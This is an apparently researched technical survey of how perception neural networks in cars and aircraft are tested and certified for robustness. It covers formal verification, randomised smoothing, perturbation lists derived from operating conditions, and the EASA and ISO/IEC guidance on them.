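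The usual solution is to split the problem into cases, a technique called branch and bound. If h₂ is zero or more, both units are on and m = 2x₂, which is at least 0.4. If h₂ is negative, z₂ is zero and m = h₁, which is at least 0.9. The margin is positive in both cases, so this network has no error within 0.3 either. The same procedure would expose the error in the three-unit network, because it must cover the case where the third unit is on. However, each ReLU that might be on or off can double the number of cases. Modern verifiers reduce the number of splits by using bounds that are linear functions of the inputs, which preserve more information about how the units depend on one another.

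To certify image classifiers, researchers mostly use norm balls, which contain every image within a given distance of the original. The distance may be the largest change to any single pixel value, as here, or the Euclidean distance. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that the model misclassifies no image in the ball.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

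An annual competition tracks the field's progress. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports eleven. In 2026 the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the required property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The proposers selected the problems for difficulty, and many do not involve images, so this 94% success rate is not a certified accuracy.

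The perception problems give a better idea of the limits:

| Problem | Network parameters | Permitted change |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 on ImageNet photographs | 138 million | From one pixel to every value in the image |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Every pixel value, within one of five limits |
| Indoor objects (MetaRoom) | 0.5–7.4 million | Tiny movements of the camera |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | Every value, by up to 1/255 |

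The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The VGG-16 set has only 18 problems, and some of them allow very few pixels to change. The vision transformers have only two or three layers because their designers kept them shallow and narrow to make verification feasible. They classify about 60% of clean images correctly, and transformers in current use are far larger. The object detector is a modified YOLOv2 with a much smaller network at its core and images of 52 × 52 pixels. Verification must prove that at least one predicted box still identifies the right object. That would not rule out additional false boxes, which could also make a car brake.

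For small norm balls, Ladner and colleagues list the accuracies of six image classifiers that one of the organisers trained specifically for certification. The table shows three of these classifiers and a result for handwritten digits from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Images | Limit per value | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
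|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Other methods do somewhat better in individual settings. One method compared in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reaches 40.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. But nobody could present a certified accuracy of 35% or 40% as evidence that a perception model is safe, and these images are much simpler than road scenes.

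Some of the shortfall is due to the verifier. A wider version of the CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 had higher clean accuracy (85.4%) but lower certified accuracy (60.3%). With a cutoff of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of images for the wider network and 6.6% for the narrower one. The true share of robust images could therefore be from 60.3% to 74.6% for the wider network and from 66.0% to 72.6% for the narrower one, so the results don't show which is more robust.

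A proof's reliability also depends on the software that produced it. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect answer or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 94 for the fourth-placed verifier and 955 for an unfinished one with a late bug. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers produced it in two months with an AI coding assistant. These counts probably miss some errors, because the competition rejects a claimed proof only if another entrant produces a valid counterexample. One set of problems, SoundnessBench, addresses this by using networks with known errors that gradient attacks struggle to find. In the long term, the organisers aim to make verifiers output proofs that others can check.

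### Turning noise tests into certificates

Randomised smoothing replaces reasoning about the network's internal structure with random sampling, so it works on networks of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that most later work uses. The method turns any classifier f into a new classifier, g. To classify x, g adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of x, runs f on each and returns the most common label.

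Let p_A be a lower limit on the probability that f gives the winning label on a noisy copy, and p_B an upper limit on the probability of any other label. Then g gives the same label at every point whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a fraction p of the area under a standard bell curve to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. Setting p_B to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

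Cohen and colleagues prove that a classifier f loses the vote soonest, as the image x moves in a direction δ, if its decision boundary is flat and at right angles to δ, with every wrong answer on the far side. For a share p_A of the noise to fall on the near side, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away from x. As the image moves towards the boundary, more of the noisy copies cross it, and the vote is tied when the image reaches it. Any other f with the same p_A keeps its majority at least that long.

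To certify an image, Cohen and colleagues first classify 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label. They then classify 100,000 fresh copies, count that label, and use the exact binomial interval to find p_A. If p_A is above one half they certify the radius, and otherwise they abstain. The best possible result is that all 100,000 copies agree. At 99.9% confidence the zero-failure bound then gives

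p_A = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993,

and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8. The largest radius that 100,000 agreeing samples can certify is therefore about 3.8σ, even if f is right everywhere. A million samples would raise it only to about 4.3σ.

This radius is small compared with the noise. For a 32 × 32 colour image and σ = 0.1, the noise is about 5.54 long, while the certificate covers changes of length 0.38 at most. But it covers every change of that length, including those an attacker would choose.

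Such a certificate applies to g, but a noise test normally accompanies the deployment of f, so passing the test does not certify the deployed model. Suppose f is wrong in a small region close to x that contains one in a million of the noisy copies. About 90% of the time, f will give the same answer on all 100,000 copies, and g then receives its radius of 3.8σ. The vote is correct throughout that ball, but a car that runs f is still exposed to the errors in the small region. What a noise test implies about the distance from x to the nearest error of f is a separate question.

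A developer can deploy g instead, but g needs more computation and sometimes abstains, returning no prediction. On ImageNet with 100 noisy copies per image, each prediction took 0.15 seconds and g abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies it abstained on only 1%, but this takes a hundred times as much computation. An attacker can also make g abstain often with a change just inside the certified radius. A vehicle needs a safe way to respond when g abstains, and the certificate does not provide one.

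The classifier f must also classify heavily noised inputs correctly, which ordinary training doesn't prepare it to do. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares smoothing with and without noise in training. On CIFAR-10, with uniform noise and certificates for changes that add up to at most 0.5 over all values, certified accuracy was 69.8% with noise training and 10.2% without, which is about what a constant answer would achieve on ten classes.

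Cohen and colleagues used noise training to certify 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3. A radius of 1 allows a change to one pixel value across its full range, or to 1,000 values by 8/255 of that range each. The three classifiers were 67%, 57% and 44% accurate on unaltered images, compared with about 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50, the type of network they smoothed. Later methods have improved on these results. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that methods using diffusion models (image generators that work by removing noise) still lead on ImageNet, although its own method is 9 to 12 times faster.

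### Certificates for camera movement, blur and weather

Cohen and colleagues also proved that Gaussian smoothing, without further knowledge of f, can certify nothing larger than a Euclidean ball. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions to regions that stretch further in some directions than in others. But many physical changes don't fit in a ball of any useful size. Shifting a photograph of a black-and-white sign sideways by one pixel changes some pixels at the edges from black to white. The largest change to a single value is 1, the full range, so a ball measured by the largest change would have to include every possible image to include the shifted one.

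The alternative is to verify over the physical quantity that changes, such as an angle. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) already covered twelve transformations, including blurs and geometric changes, and showed that verification time grows only polynomially with image size. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) presents an exact verifier and notes that it could handle blur if the blurred images form a union of polytopes (regions with flat sides). The paper leaves open the harder problem of defining which images look the same to a person.

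Camera movement has since become one of the better-developed cases. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) introduced a technique for transformations such as rotation, which Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extended to changes of perspective. A homography is the mapping between two views of a flat surface, for example a traffic sign seen from two angles. Their method treats each pixel's value as a function of the camera's position and angle and proceeds in four steps:

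1. Use the camera's geometry to find which point of the original image each pixel now shows, and blend the neighbouring pixels to get its value.
2. Divide the range of angles into pieces, sample the pixel's value in each, and fit straight lines below and above the samples.
3. Calculate how far the true value could cross those lines between samples, and move the lines outwards by that amount.
4. Pass the resulting limits for all pixels to a verifier.

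The third step turns samples into a proof. It requires a Lipschitz constant, which is a limit on how fast the value can change. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5 at two angles 0.1° apart and can't change by more than 2 per degree. Between those angles, it can rise by at most 0.1 before it must fall back toward 0.5, so it never exceeds 0.6. Random tests of a camera's angle lack such a limit, so they can't prove anything about the angles they skip.

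Durand and colleagues found systematic vulnerabilities to changes of perspective in networks from the verification competition, and vulnerabilities to camera movement in a classifier that judges whether a runway is visible. Their method assumes that the scene is mostly flat and that nothing comes between the camera and the object as the viewpoint changes, so it suits signs, road markings and runways better than pedestrians.

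The ranges can also be very small. In the competition's MetaRoom problems, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025°. A camera on a moving vehicle would shake far more. These problems also replace the movement with separate limits on each pixel, which ignores that all the pixels move together.

For other changes, researchers often place a second network in front of the perception model to generate the changed images, and verify the two as one. *veriFIRE* (2026) does this for an industrial wildfire detector. The sensor's manufacturer supplied an exact formula for blur, but current verifiers can't easily handle it, so the developers trained a network to imitate it. Its inputs are two offsets, the spread of the blur and the intensity of the target. The developers consider the imitation error negligible compared with the sensor's own noise. Other researchers have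 used a learned generator for shear, a slanting distortion, on handwritten digits, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* devotes a chapter to certificates of this type for real-world shifts. Such a proof covers only the images the generator can produce and doesn't apply to real blur that differs from them, so the generator has to be part of the safety case.

Generators also make large networks easier to verify by reducing the number of inputs. In one competition problem, a generator produces pictures of a vehicle at a given distance and a second network estimates that distance. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs can vary.

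Weather takes more parameters to describe. *A Semantic Decoupling-Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies* (2026) describes rain with six, including the density, length and direction of the drops, and uses an optimiser to search for settings that mislead a vision-language model. This is worst-case evaluation over something that resembles a real hazard, but if the search found no harmful rain, that would not prove that none exists, just as a failed gradient attack does not prove that a model is robust.

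### Objections to certificates

A certificate does not cover images that nobody has tested. Goodfellow and Papernot raised this problem, noting that no one can list every natural image around which a classifier should be stable. Verifiers can prove some properties over an entire input space, but for networks with very few inputs, such as controllers whose state has two to six dimensions. For perception, the best available approach is to combine proof with sampling. If the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images are a random sample of the images in use, a certified accuracy of 66.0% means that about 66% of new images have no error within 2/255, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. This figure is a probability under a distribution of images, so worst-case evaluation still requires choosing that distribution, although it does not require choosing a distribution of perturbations.

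Certifying each image as it arrives would avoid this, but certification took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds per ImageNet image. The correct label is unknown in use, so the certificate would also show only that the model's answer is stable, which can be true even when the model confidently misreads a sign.

Critics also say that norm balls have little to do with the hazards a system will meet, and the one-pixel shift supports their point. Goodfellow and Papernot called the usual balls "somewhat arbitrary". Researchers choose small balls because people agree that every image inside one has the same label, so a misclassification there is clearly an error. That justifies treating a norm ball as a minimum requirement, but not treating a certificate at 8/255 as evidence about fog. Certificates for camera movement and blur exist largely because of this objection. They still cover only the chosen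 range, so a proof for rotations up to 1° is not enough for a vehicle whose camera can turn by 3°.

The loss of clean accuracy is a harder objection to answer. The CIFAR-10 network with certificates at 2/255 misclassifies 16.5% of clean images, whereas the ordinarily trained network in the earlier comparison misclassified 7.1%. The two have different architectures, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large. On MNIST the loss is very small. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports a training method that improved on earlier ones in both clean and adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10, but giving more weight to robustness still lowered its clean accuracy.

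Developers who only want to search for errors can avoid this loss of accuracy on clean images, because gradient attacks also work on networks with ordinary training. If they want proofs, they usually have to train the network for that purpose, and it then makes extra mistakes on clean images every day, whether or not anyone attacks the system. Whether the proofs justify those mistakes depends on how likely an attack or a persistent harmful condition is, which worst-case methods do not estimate.

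## The case for perturbations derived from operating conditions

Failure probabilities and certificates both depend on the choice of perturbations, and the third view makes that choice the first step. Its supporters start from the ODD (the system's specified operating conditions), identify which of those conditions could lead to harm, and derive the perturbations from those. Random noise is then one test among several, and it counts only if the sensor can produce similar noise.

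Much certification guidance follows this order because the engineers who certify aircraft and cars already begin with hazards. They work out what could go wrong, trace each hazard to its causes, and set requirements to control those causes. The same procedure applies to the new causes that a perception model adds.

### From a hazard to a test

A hypothetical car brakes automatically for pedestrians. Its ODD includes speeds up to 50 km/h, visibility down to 100 metres, and lit streets at night. The hazard is that the car fails to brake for someone on a crossing. At 50 km/h it travels about 14 metres during one second of processing and brake build-up, and another 19 metres braking to a stop at 5 m/s². If the detector has to find pedestrians from 50 metres away, the car has about 17 metres to spare.

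Fog could make the detector miss a pedestrian at that distance. Visibility, V, is roughly the distance at which 5% of an object's contrast remains. In uniform fog, the share that remains at distance d is

t = 0.05^(d/V).

In fog, the camera records a brightness of tJ + (1 − t)A, where J is the object's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog and t is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera. Suppose a pedestrian's dark coat has a brightness of 0.1, the pavement behind it 0.4 and the fog 0.8. With a visibility of 100 metres and the pedestrian 50 metres away, t is 0.22, so the coat appears at 0.64 and the pavement at 0.71. The difference between them falls from 0.3 in clear air to 0.07. A tester can use this formula to simulate fog from clear air down to a visibility of 100 metres. Weather stations record visibility, so the tester can compare these conditions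 with weather records, which isn't possible with a fog severity of 3 out of 5.

Darkness can also cause noisy images, because it makes shot noise stronger relative to the signal. A pixel that collects N electrons during an exposure has shot noise of about √N, which is 1% of the signal for 10,000 electrons and 10% for 100. If the darkest scene in the ODD gives about 100 electrons per pixel, the tester should therefore use random noise of about 10% of the signal for that scene.

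Fog and darkness are much worse together. Noise of 10% makes the brightness of the foggy pavement vary by about 0.07 from pixel to pixel, which is as large as the difference between the pavement and the coat. In the same fog by day, that difference would be about ten times the noise, and in the same darkness without fog, several times the noise. A detector can average over many pixels, so it might still find the pedestrian. But a tester who only tried fog and darkness separately would not find out how hard the combination is.

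The acceptance threshold can also come from the hazard. Suppose the safety analysis allows the detector to miss one pedestrian in 10,000 overall and reserves a tenth of that allowance for thick fog, which accounts for 1% of encounters. The permitted miss rate in thick fog is then

(0.1 × 1/10,000) / 0.01 = 1/1,000.

About 3,000 independent encounters in thick fog without a miss would establish this at 95% confidence, by the zero-failure bound. If thick fog accounted for 5% of encounters, the limit would drop to one in 5,000 and the test would need about 15,000 encounters. The table gives the result for fog and three other causes, with invented but plausible numbers.

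| Cause | Range from the ODD | Test | Acceptance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Visibility from 100 m upwards | Simulated fog that thickens with distance, checked against recordings | One miss in 1,000 in thick fog |
| Darkness | 100 to 10,000 electrons per pixel | Random shot noise at several light levels | One miss in 5,000 at night |
| Knocked camera | Rotation of up to 2° | Search or proof over all angles | No miss at any angle in the test scenes |
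| Dirty lens | Up to 10% of the lens covered | Recordings through dirty lenses | A detection or a warning to the driver |

Random sampling suits the noise in a dark scene. It suits a camera knocked out of alignment less well, because a harmful angle would persist until someone repaired the camera. In this approach, the physical cause of a perturbation determines whether the tester should sample, search or attempt a proof.

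### EASA's objectives for aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies similar reasoning in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, from March 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work with them as a team (Level 2). One of its use cases is a visual landing guidance system. The paper is not binding, but EASA can refer to it when a company applies for certification. It sets out numbered objectives, most with an "anticipated" means of compliance, the kind of evidence EASA expects to accept.

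Under Objective LM-12, the applicant should verify that the trained model is stable across its whole ODD. The tests should cover fluctuations that the applicant expects in operation, such as sensor noise. They should include ordinary conditions, edge cases, where one ODD parameter has a rare value, and corner cases, where several do. For a runway detector, an ordinary case might be a dry runway at noon, and a corner case might be a wet runway at dusk with the sun low behind it. The applicant would have to add sensor noise to both. Under a related objective, LM-02, the strength of the perturbation should represent the ODD. Tests with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 could therefore be part of the evidence for LM-12 only if the applicant can show that the aircraft's camera produces such noise.

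Objective LM-13 concerns robustness in adverse conditions. It calls for tests in difficult weather within the ODD, with snow and fog as examples, and adds two further sets of test cases:

- out-of-distribution cases, whose inputs differ from those the model should normally receive;
- adversarial cases, which are "not based on the requirements" but may still affect the model's behaviour.

EASA defines adversarial cases more broadly than the gradient attacks studied in machine learning, including anything a tester can think of that the requirements omit. It also suggests using optimisation tools to imitate an attacker, then adding the harmful inputs to the training data and retraining the model. EASA calls formal methods promising for LM-13 but notes that they currently appear limited to local evaluations, such as checking inputs close to a single image.

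The usual noise test thus covers part of LM-12 and little of LM-13. Even for LM-12, an applicant would need to run it throughout the ODD. LM-16 adds a check that the evaluation of the model's performance covers all pairs of ODD parameters. This is realistic because ten parameters with three values each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs of values, and a single test scene covers 45 of those pairs.

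Covering all pairs can still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. Suppose a detector fails only when the sun is low, the runway is wet and the lens is scratched. Four scenes are enough to cover every pair of values:

| Scene | Low sun | Wet runway | Scratched lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the four has all three conditions, so the detector would pass. LM-12 and LM-13 also call for corner cases, which might catch the failure, but only if someone chooses that combination.

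The applicant then has to repeat the stability and robustness tests on the inference model, the version converted to run on the aircraft's computer. Conversion can change the model's arithmetic and therefore its outputs. EASA's list of test cases for this version still includes bad weather and out-of-distribution inputs but no longer includes adversarial cases. EASA may have left them out because a separate objective is for the applicant to show that conversion has not harmed the model's properties.

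### Limits on criticality and the proposed regulation

Aviation engineers assign each function a development assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, through D, where it would be minor, to E, where it would have no safety effect. In Issue 02, EASA initially restricts its guidance on unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data, to level D and its equivalents in air traffic management, partly because it is hard to bound such a model's errors on new data.

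The industry is preparing its own standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's annual report for 2025 still listed ED-324 as under development (EUROCAE, 2026). According to slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two bodies writing it, the standard covers supervised models that don't adapt in use, up to level C, where a failure would be major. A runway detector could fall within that limit if the pilots or other instruments would catch its errors reliably enough, but not if its failure could by itself cause a crash.

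EASA began to turn its guidance into regulation in November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning. It also mentions a second proposal, planned for 2026, which would apply the general framework to the rules for each branch of aviation. Public comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had yet to respond to them and that the second proposal was still to come.

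EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which may operate with the human user at a distance or absent. An absent pilot cannot correct the system when it misses a runway, so the safety case at Level 3 has to rely more on evidence about the model.

### Thresholds set before the test

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are writing a series of standards, 24029, for all neural networks, not just those in aircraft. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods for assessing robustness. In a draft of Part 3, on statistical methods, ISO/IEC (2025) describe two ways of finding perturbations. The top-down way is to break the intended domain into parts, such as weather, lighting and road conditions for an autonomous vehicle. The bottom-up way is to collect failures in the field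 and look for kinds of perturbation that nobody had identified.

The draft of December 2025, which ISO circulated for comment and may still change, favours the top-down approach at the start of a project. The developers should describe the type, variability and intensity of the perturbations formally and justify the description. During testing they then have to:

1. cover the domain as far as possible with representative data;
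2. compare the results in each part of the domain with a threshold for that part;
3. consider each perturbation separately where possible;
4. test "meaningful combinations of perturbations".

One of several pass criteria in the draft compares a model's performance in expected and unexpected conditions and counts the model as robust if the drop is below a threshold. This rule can favour the wrong model. Suppose model A finds 99% of pedestrians in clear air and 96% in fog, while model B finds 80% and 79%. If the permitted drop is two percentage points, B passes and A fails, although B misses 21 pedestrians in 100 in fog and A misses only four. A safety case that uses this rule also needs a limit on the error rate.

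Another rule compares the share of failed tests with a threshold, and a third, for which the draft cites Webb and colleagues, compares an estimated probability of failure with a threshold. The draft also classes resistance to adversarial inputs as part of robustness within the intended domain and proposes measuring it with gradient attacks. It therefore allows the evidence that supporters of the other two views want, but requires developers to describe the domain first and relate each result to it.

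The draft calls its statistical approaches "not sound", in contrast to formal methods. A method is sound if every property it claims to prove is true, and random tests can't guarantee that. Someone who considers a measured failure probability sufficient could agree but argue that a 95% upper limit is still useful. The draft adds that statistical approaches can explore the entire input space and find counterexamples.

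The draft requires the developer to set the threshold before the assessment and justify it. This prevents the most obvious abuse, which is to run the test and then declare the score good enough. But a developer may still set the threshold during development, after evaluating the model's baseline performance, and it could then simply reflect what the current model can do. If the model misses 3% of pedestrians in fog and the developer then chooses a limit of 4%, the limit is set before the formal test but isn't based on how many missed pedestrians are acceptable.

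### Road vehicles and the EU AI Act

Two international documents apply this hazard-based approach to cars. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when no part has broken but the system is not good enough for the situation, such as a camera system that can't pick out a pedestrian in fog. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer has to show that the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptably low. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this kind of analysis to AI components and calls for a structured argument that the components meet their safety requirements.

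Article 15 of the EU AI Act more generally requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of robustness and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Where appropriate, their security measures must also address inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article sets no numerical level and prescribes no test. It doesn't apply directly to aircraft or cars, but EU lawmakers have to take it into account in the rules for each sector, which is why EASA links its notice to the part of the Act that contains Article 15.

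In June 2026, the EU Parliament approved postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems (McGinley, 2026, *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act*). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components in products covered by EU sectoral law. Even once the rules apply, the Act will not specify how much fog a developer should test.

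### Counting combinations of conditions

Existing frameworks, including ISO 21448 and AMLAS, recognise that robustness matters but don't provide a systematic and manageable way to identify every degraded condition. In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) try to fill this gap for car cameras. Situation coverage divides the operating conditions into a grid of distinct situations and measures how many of them a set of tests or requirements includes. The traditional software measure, how much of the code the tests run, reveals little about perception because a neural network runs much the same code on every image.

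The method has three stages. First, experts take an existing list of thirty causes of camera degradation and keep those that change the brightness or position of pixels. They give each cause a few discrete states, such as none, low and high, and record which causes tend to occur together. Second, they combine the states within each group of causes and remove impossible combinations. Third, they turn each remaining combination into a requirement for the perception model.

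| Group | Causes | Examples | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing differences | 5 | Misaligned lens, impure glass | 72 |
| Change over time | 4 | Ageing electronics, vibrating mount | 36 |
| Usage | 6 | Scratches, obstructions, impacts | 108 |
| Environment | 3 | Low light, extreme temperature | 12 |
| Interaction with the vehicle | 4 | Windshield distortion, unstable power | 24 |

The causes in the usage group have 144 combinations, of which 36 drop out, and the five groups together give a manageable 252 situations. Shahbeigi and colleagues give an example requirement that, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct positions, under all the conditions in a given row of the table. The first row for the usage group has no degradation. In the last, something has hit the car and knocked the camera out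 of place, and the lens is dirty, badly scratched and heavily obstructed. No detector is likely to meet the requirement under those conditions, so the safety case would have to show that the car detects the problem and stops relying on the camera.

The number of situations is manageable only because the groups stay separate. Combining all five would give 72 × 36 × 108 × 12 × 24, or about 81 million situations. But keeping them separate leaves out combinations that the experts would expect. For example, a vibrating mount often occurs with a misplaced camera, but neither grid contains both because the vibrating mount belongs to the "change over time" group and the misplacement to the "usage" group. Shahbeigi and colleagues regard scale as an open problem and plan to develop ways to identify the most critical situations.

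Their definition of the states has a more basic problem. A lens scratch counts as "low" if the perception model can tolerate it and "high" if it impairs detection. If engineers apply this definition to the detector under test, the detector will necessarily pass every test with low scratches and fail every test with high ones. The grid needs a physical measure that does not depend on the model, such as the scratch's length or how much light it scatters. Visibility in the braking car example is such a measure, because a weather station can record it without the detector.

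The grid also omits how often each situation occurs, so testing all 252 situations can't produce a failure probability for operation until someone adds those frequencies. The example requirement also has no permitted miss rate. If the developer allowed one miss in 1,000 in every situation, demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence would take about 3,000 error-free encounters per situation, or about 756,000 in total.

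### Who justifies the list and the thresholds

Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the list to sensor engineers, safety assessors and application specialists, although their paper presents this consultation only as an illustration. Under EASA's guidance, the applicant writes the ODD and must reassess it once the inference model runs on the aircraft's computer. The applicant also defines and documents the acceptable levels of stability and robustness, so the company seeking approval has a large say in what counts as passing. EASA can challenge its choices during certification, but a company that follows only the ISO/IEC draft may have no outside reviewer.

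EASA does tie the thresholds to one thing besides the company's preferences, the safety assessment of the whole system. The applicant has to update that assessment with the model's measured performance. If a runway detector misses more runways than the assessment assumed, the applicant has to improve the detector or change the assessment, and a reviewer can see which. The miss rate in fog was linked to the allowance for missed pedestrians in the same way. This check is only as reliable as the numbers in the assessment, including how often each condition occurs.

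The available methods for listing the conditions are weaker. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) proposes a procedure for writing an ODD because EASA requires one without giving developers further guidance on how to define it. The 2026 version applies the procedure to a neural network for collision avoidance between aircraft and obtains a more detailed ODD than others had written for the same use. That is progress, but it also means competent engineers can write quite different ODDs for the same system, and a test that covers all of a less detailed ODD may cover only part of a more detailed one.

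EASA commissioned a two-year project to find out how applicants could demonstrate that their data are complete and representative. MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) identified more than fifteen factors that influence the answer and reviewed over 80 references. The consortium, which included Airbus Protect, tried the most promising methods on aviation tasks such as finding damage in images of aircraft. No method could isolate even a few of the factors, and the consortium concluded that all of them "remain fuzzy" and require rigorous expert analysis. It still found them helpful for organising an assessment. It also suggested sorting image perturbations into levels, from pixels through objects to whole scenes and scenarios. An applicant whose list contains only noise and blur could then see that it covers only the pixel level.

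Supporters of this approach don't need to claim that experts always get the list right, because reviewers can check and correct it. Those who defend a stated perturbation distribution give the same reply. The 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C are also a list, but Hendrycks and Dietterich didn't design them for a particular car's ODD, so a reviewer can't object that some of them don't belong in it.

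### Conditions nobody listed

The experts deliberately left out some conditions. Shahbeigi and colleagues exclude causes that only affect the frame rate or drop frames, since these do not change image content. A detector that follows pedestrians from frame to frame might still lose track of one when frames are missing. The list they start from also omits reflections that create ghost images of objects, because it covers only regular patterns of degradation. A safety case can at least address these known omissions openly.

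Their list covers malicious attacks with a single entry that can be true or false. This is enough to remind the developer that attacks happen, but it doesn't describe one. An attacker chooses the change after looking for a weakness, and no range taken from weather records or camera specifications will contain every possible choice. For attacks, the approach depends on worst-case search, which EASA includes under LM-13 and the ISO/IEC draft includes in its definition of robustness.

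Conditions that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with. Out-of-distribution test cases help, but someone still has to think of them. The bottom-up approach in the ISO/IEC draft can find new conditions in field data, though for a pedestrian detector the first record of a new condition may be a collision. The draft also requires developers to keep collecting representative data during operation and to check the data against the original thresholds.

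Field data can also give a rough idea of how much the list leaves out. Suppose engineers classify the causes of 10,000 detection failures and find 30 causes that appear exactly once. The standard Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure has a new cause is then about 30/10,000, or 0.3%. It uses the causes seen only once because a list with many of them is probably still missing others. The estimate works only if the next failures arise in the same conditions as the recorded ones and the engineers notice failures when they happen. It doesn't measure how dangerous a new cause might be.

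Artificial perturbations may have some value because nobody derived them from the ODD, which is also why supporters of this approach distrust them. Li and colleagues' artificial distortions separated models whose scores on ordinary corruptions had levelled off. If two runway detectors pass every test from the ODD but one fails badly under artificial distortions, a cautious developer might prefer the other. That preference assumes that behaviour under artificial distortions predicts behaviour in unforeseen real conditions, which Li and colleagues' results don't establish.

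A developer can also have the system recognise unfamiliar inputs and hand control to a person. The ISO/IEC draft accepts this as a way to achieve robustness and suggests testing how well the system detects such inputs. At 50 km/h, a car covers the 50 metres to the crossing in 3.6 seconds, which would leave the person very little time to take over. The component that recognises unfamiliar inputs needs its own tests, and its developers can test it only on unfamiliar inputs they have collected or invented.

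## Whether random noise can reveal worst-case weakness

A noise test takes far less work than a search for the worst perturbation, but a good noise score does not seem to rule out an error close to the image. In Berghoff and colleagues' experiments, a traffic-sign network was fairly steady under Gaussian noise but had an error close to virtually every image. Noise and attacks both depend on where the decision boundary lies, however, and for a boundary of a known shape, the error rate in noise can determine the exact distance to the nearest error.

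### Noise near a flat boundary

Suppose the boundary near a clean image x is flat, with every wrong answer on the far side, and let D be the distance from x to the boundary. A tester adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Movement parallel to the boundary makes no difference, so only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. Gaussian noise of equal strength at every pixel is equally strong in every direction, so this part also has standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The model errs when it exceeds D, which happens with probability

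μ = Φ(−D/σ),

where Φ(t) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of t. Solving for the distance gives

D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

For error rates below one half, Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative and D is positive. The certified radius in randomised smoothing has the same form, but it applies to a classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies of the input. D applies to the model itself, but requires assuming that the boundary is flat.

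Ford and colleagues give an example with images of 3,072 values and noise of σ = 0.1. If the model errs on 1% of noisy copies, the nearest error is at distance 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23. A typical noise perturbation has length 5.54, about 24 times as far. Spread evenly over the image, a change of length 0.23 alters each value by about one step out of 255, which nobody would see. Noise gets longer as the number of values grows. With only three values per image, the same noise would have a typical length of 0.17, so the nearest error, still at 0.23, would be further away than a typical noisy copy.

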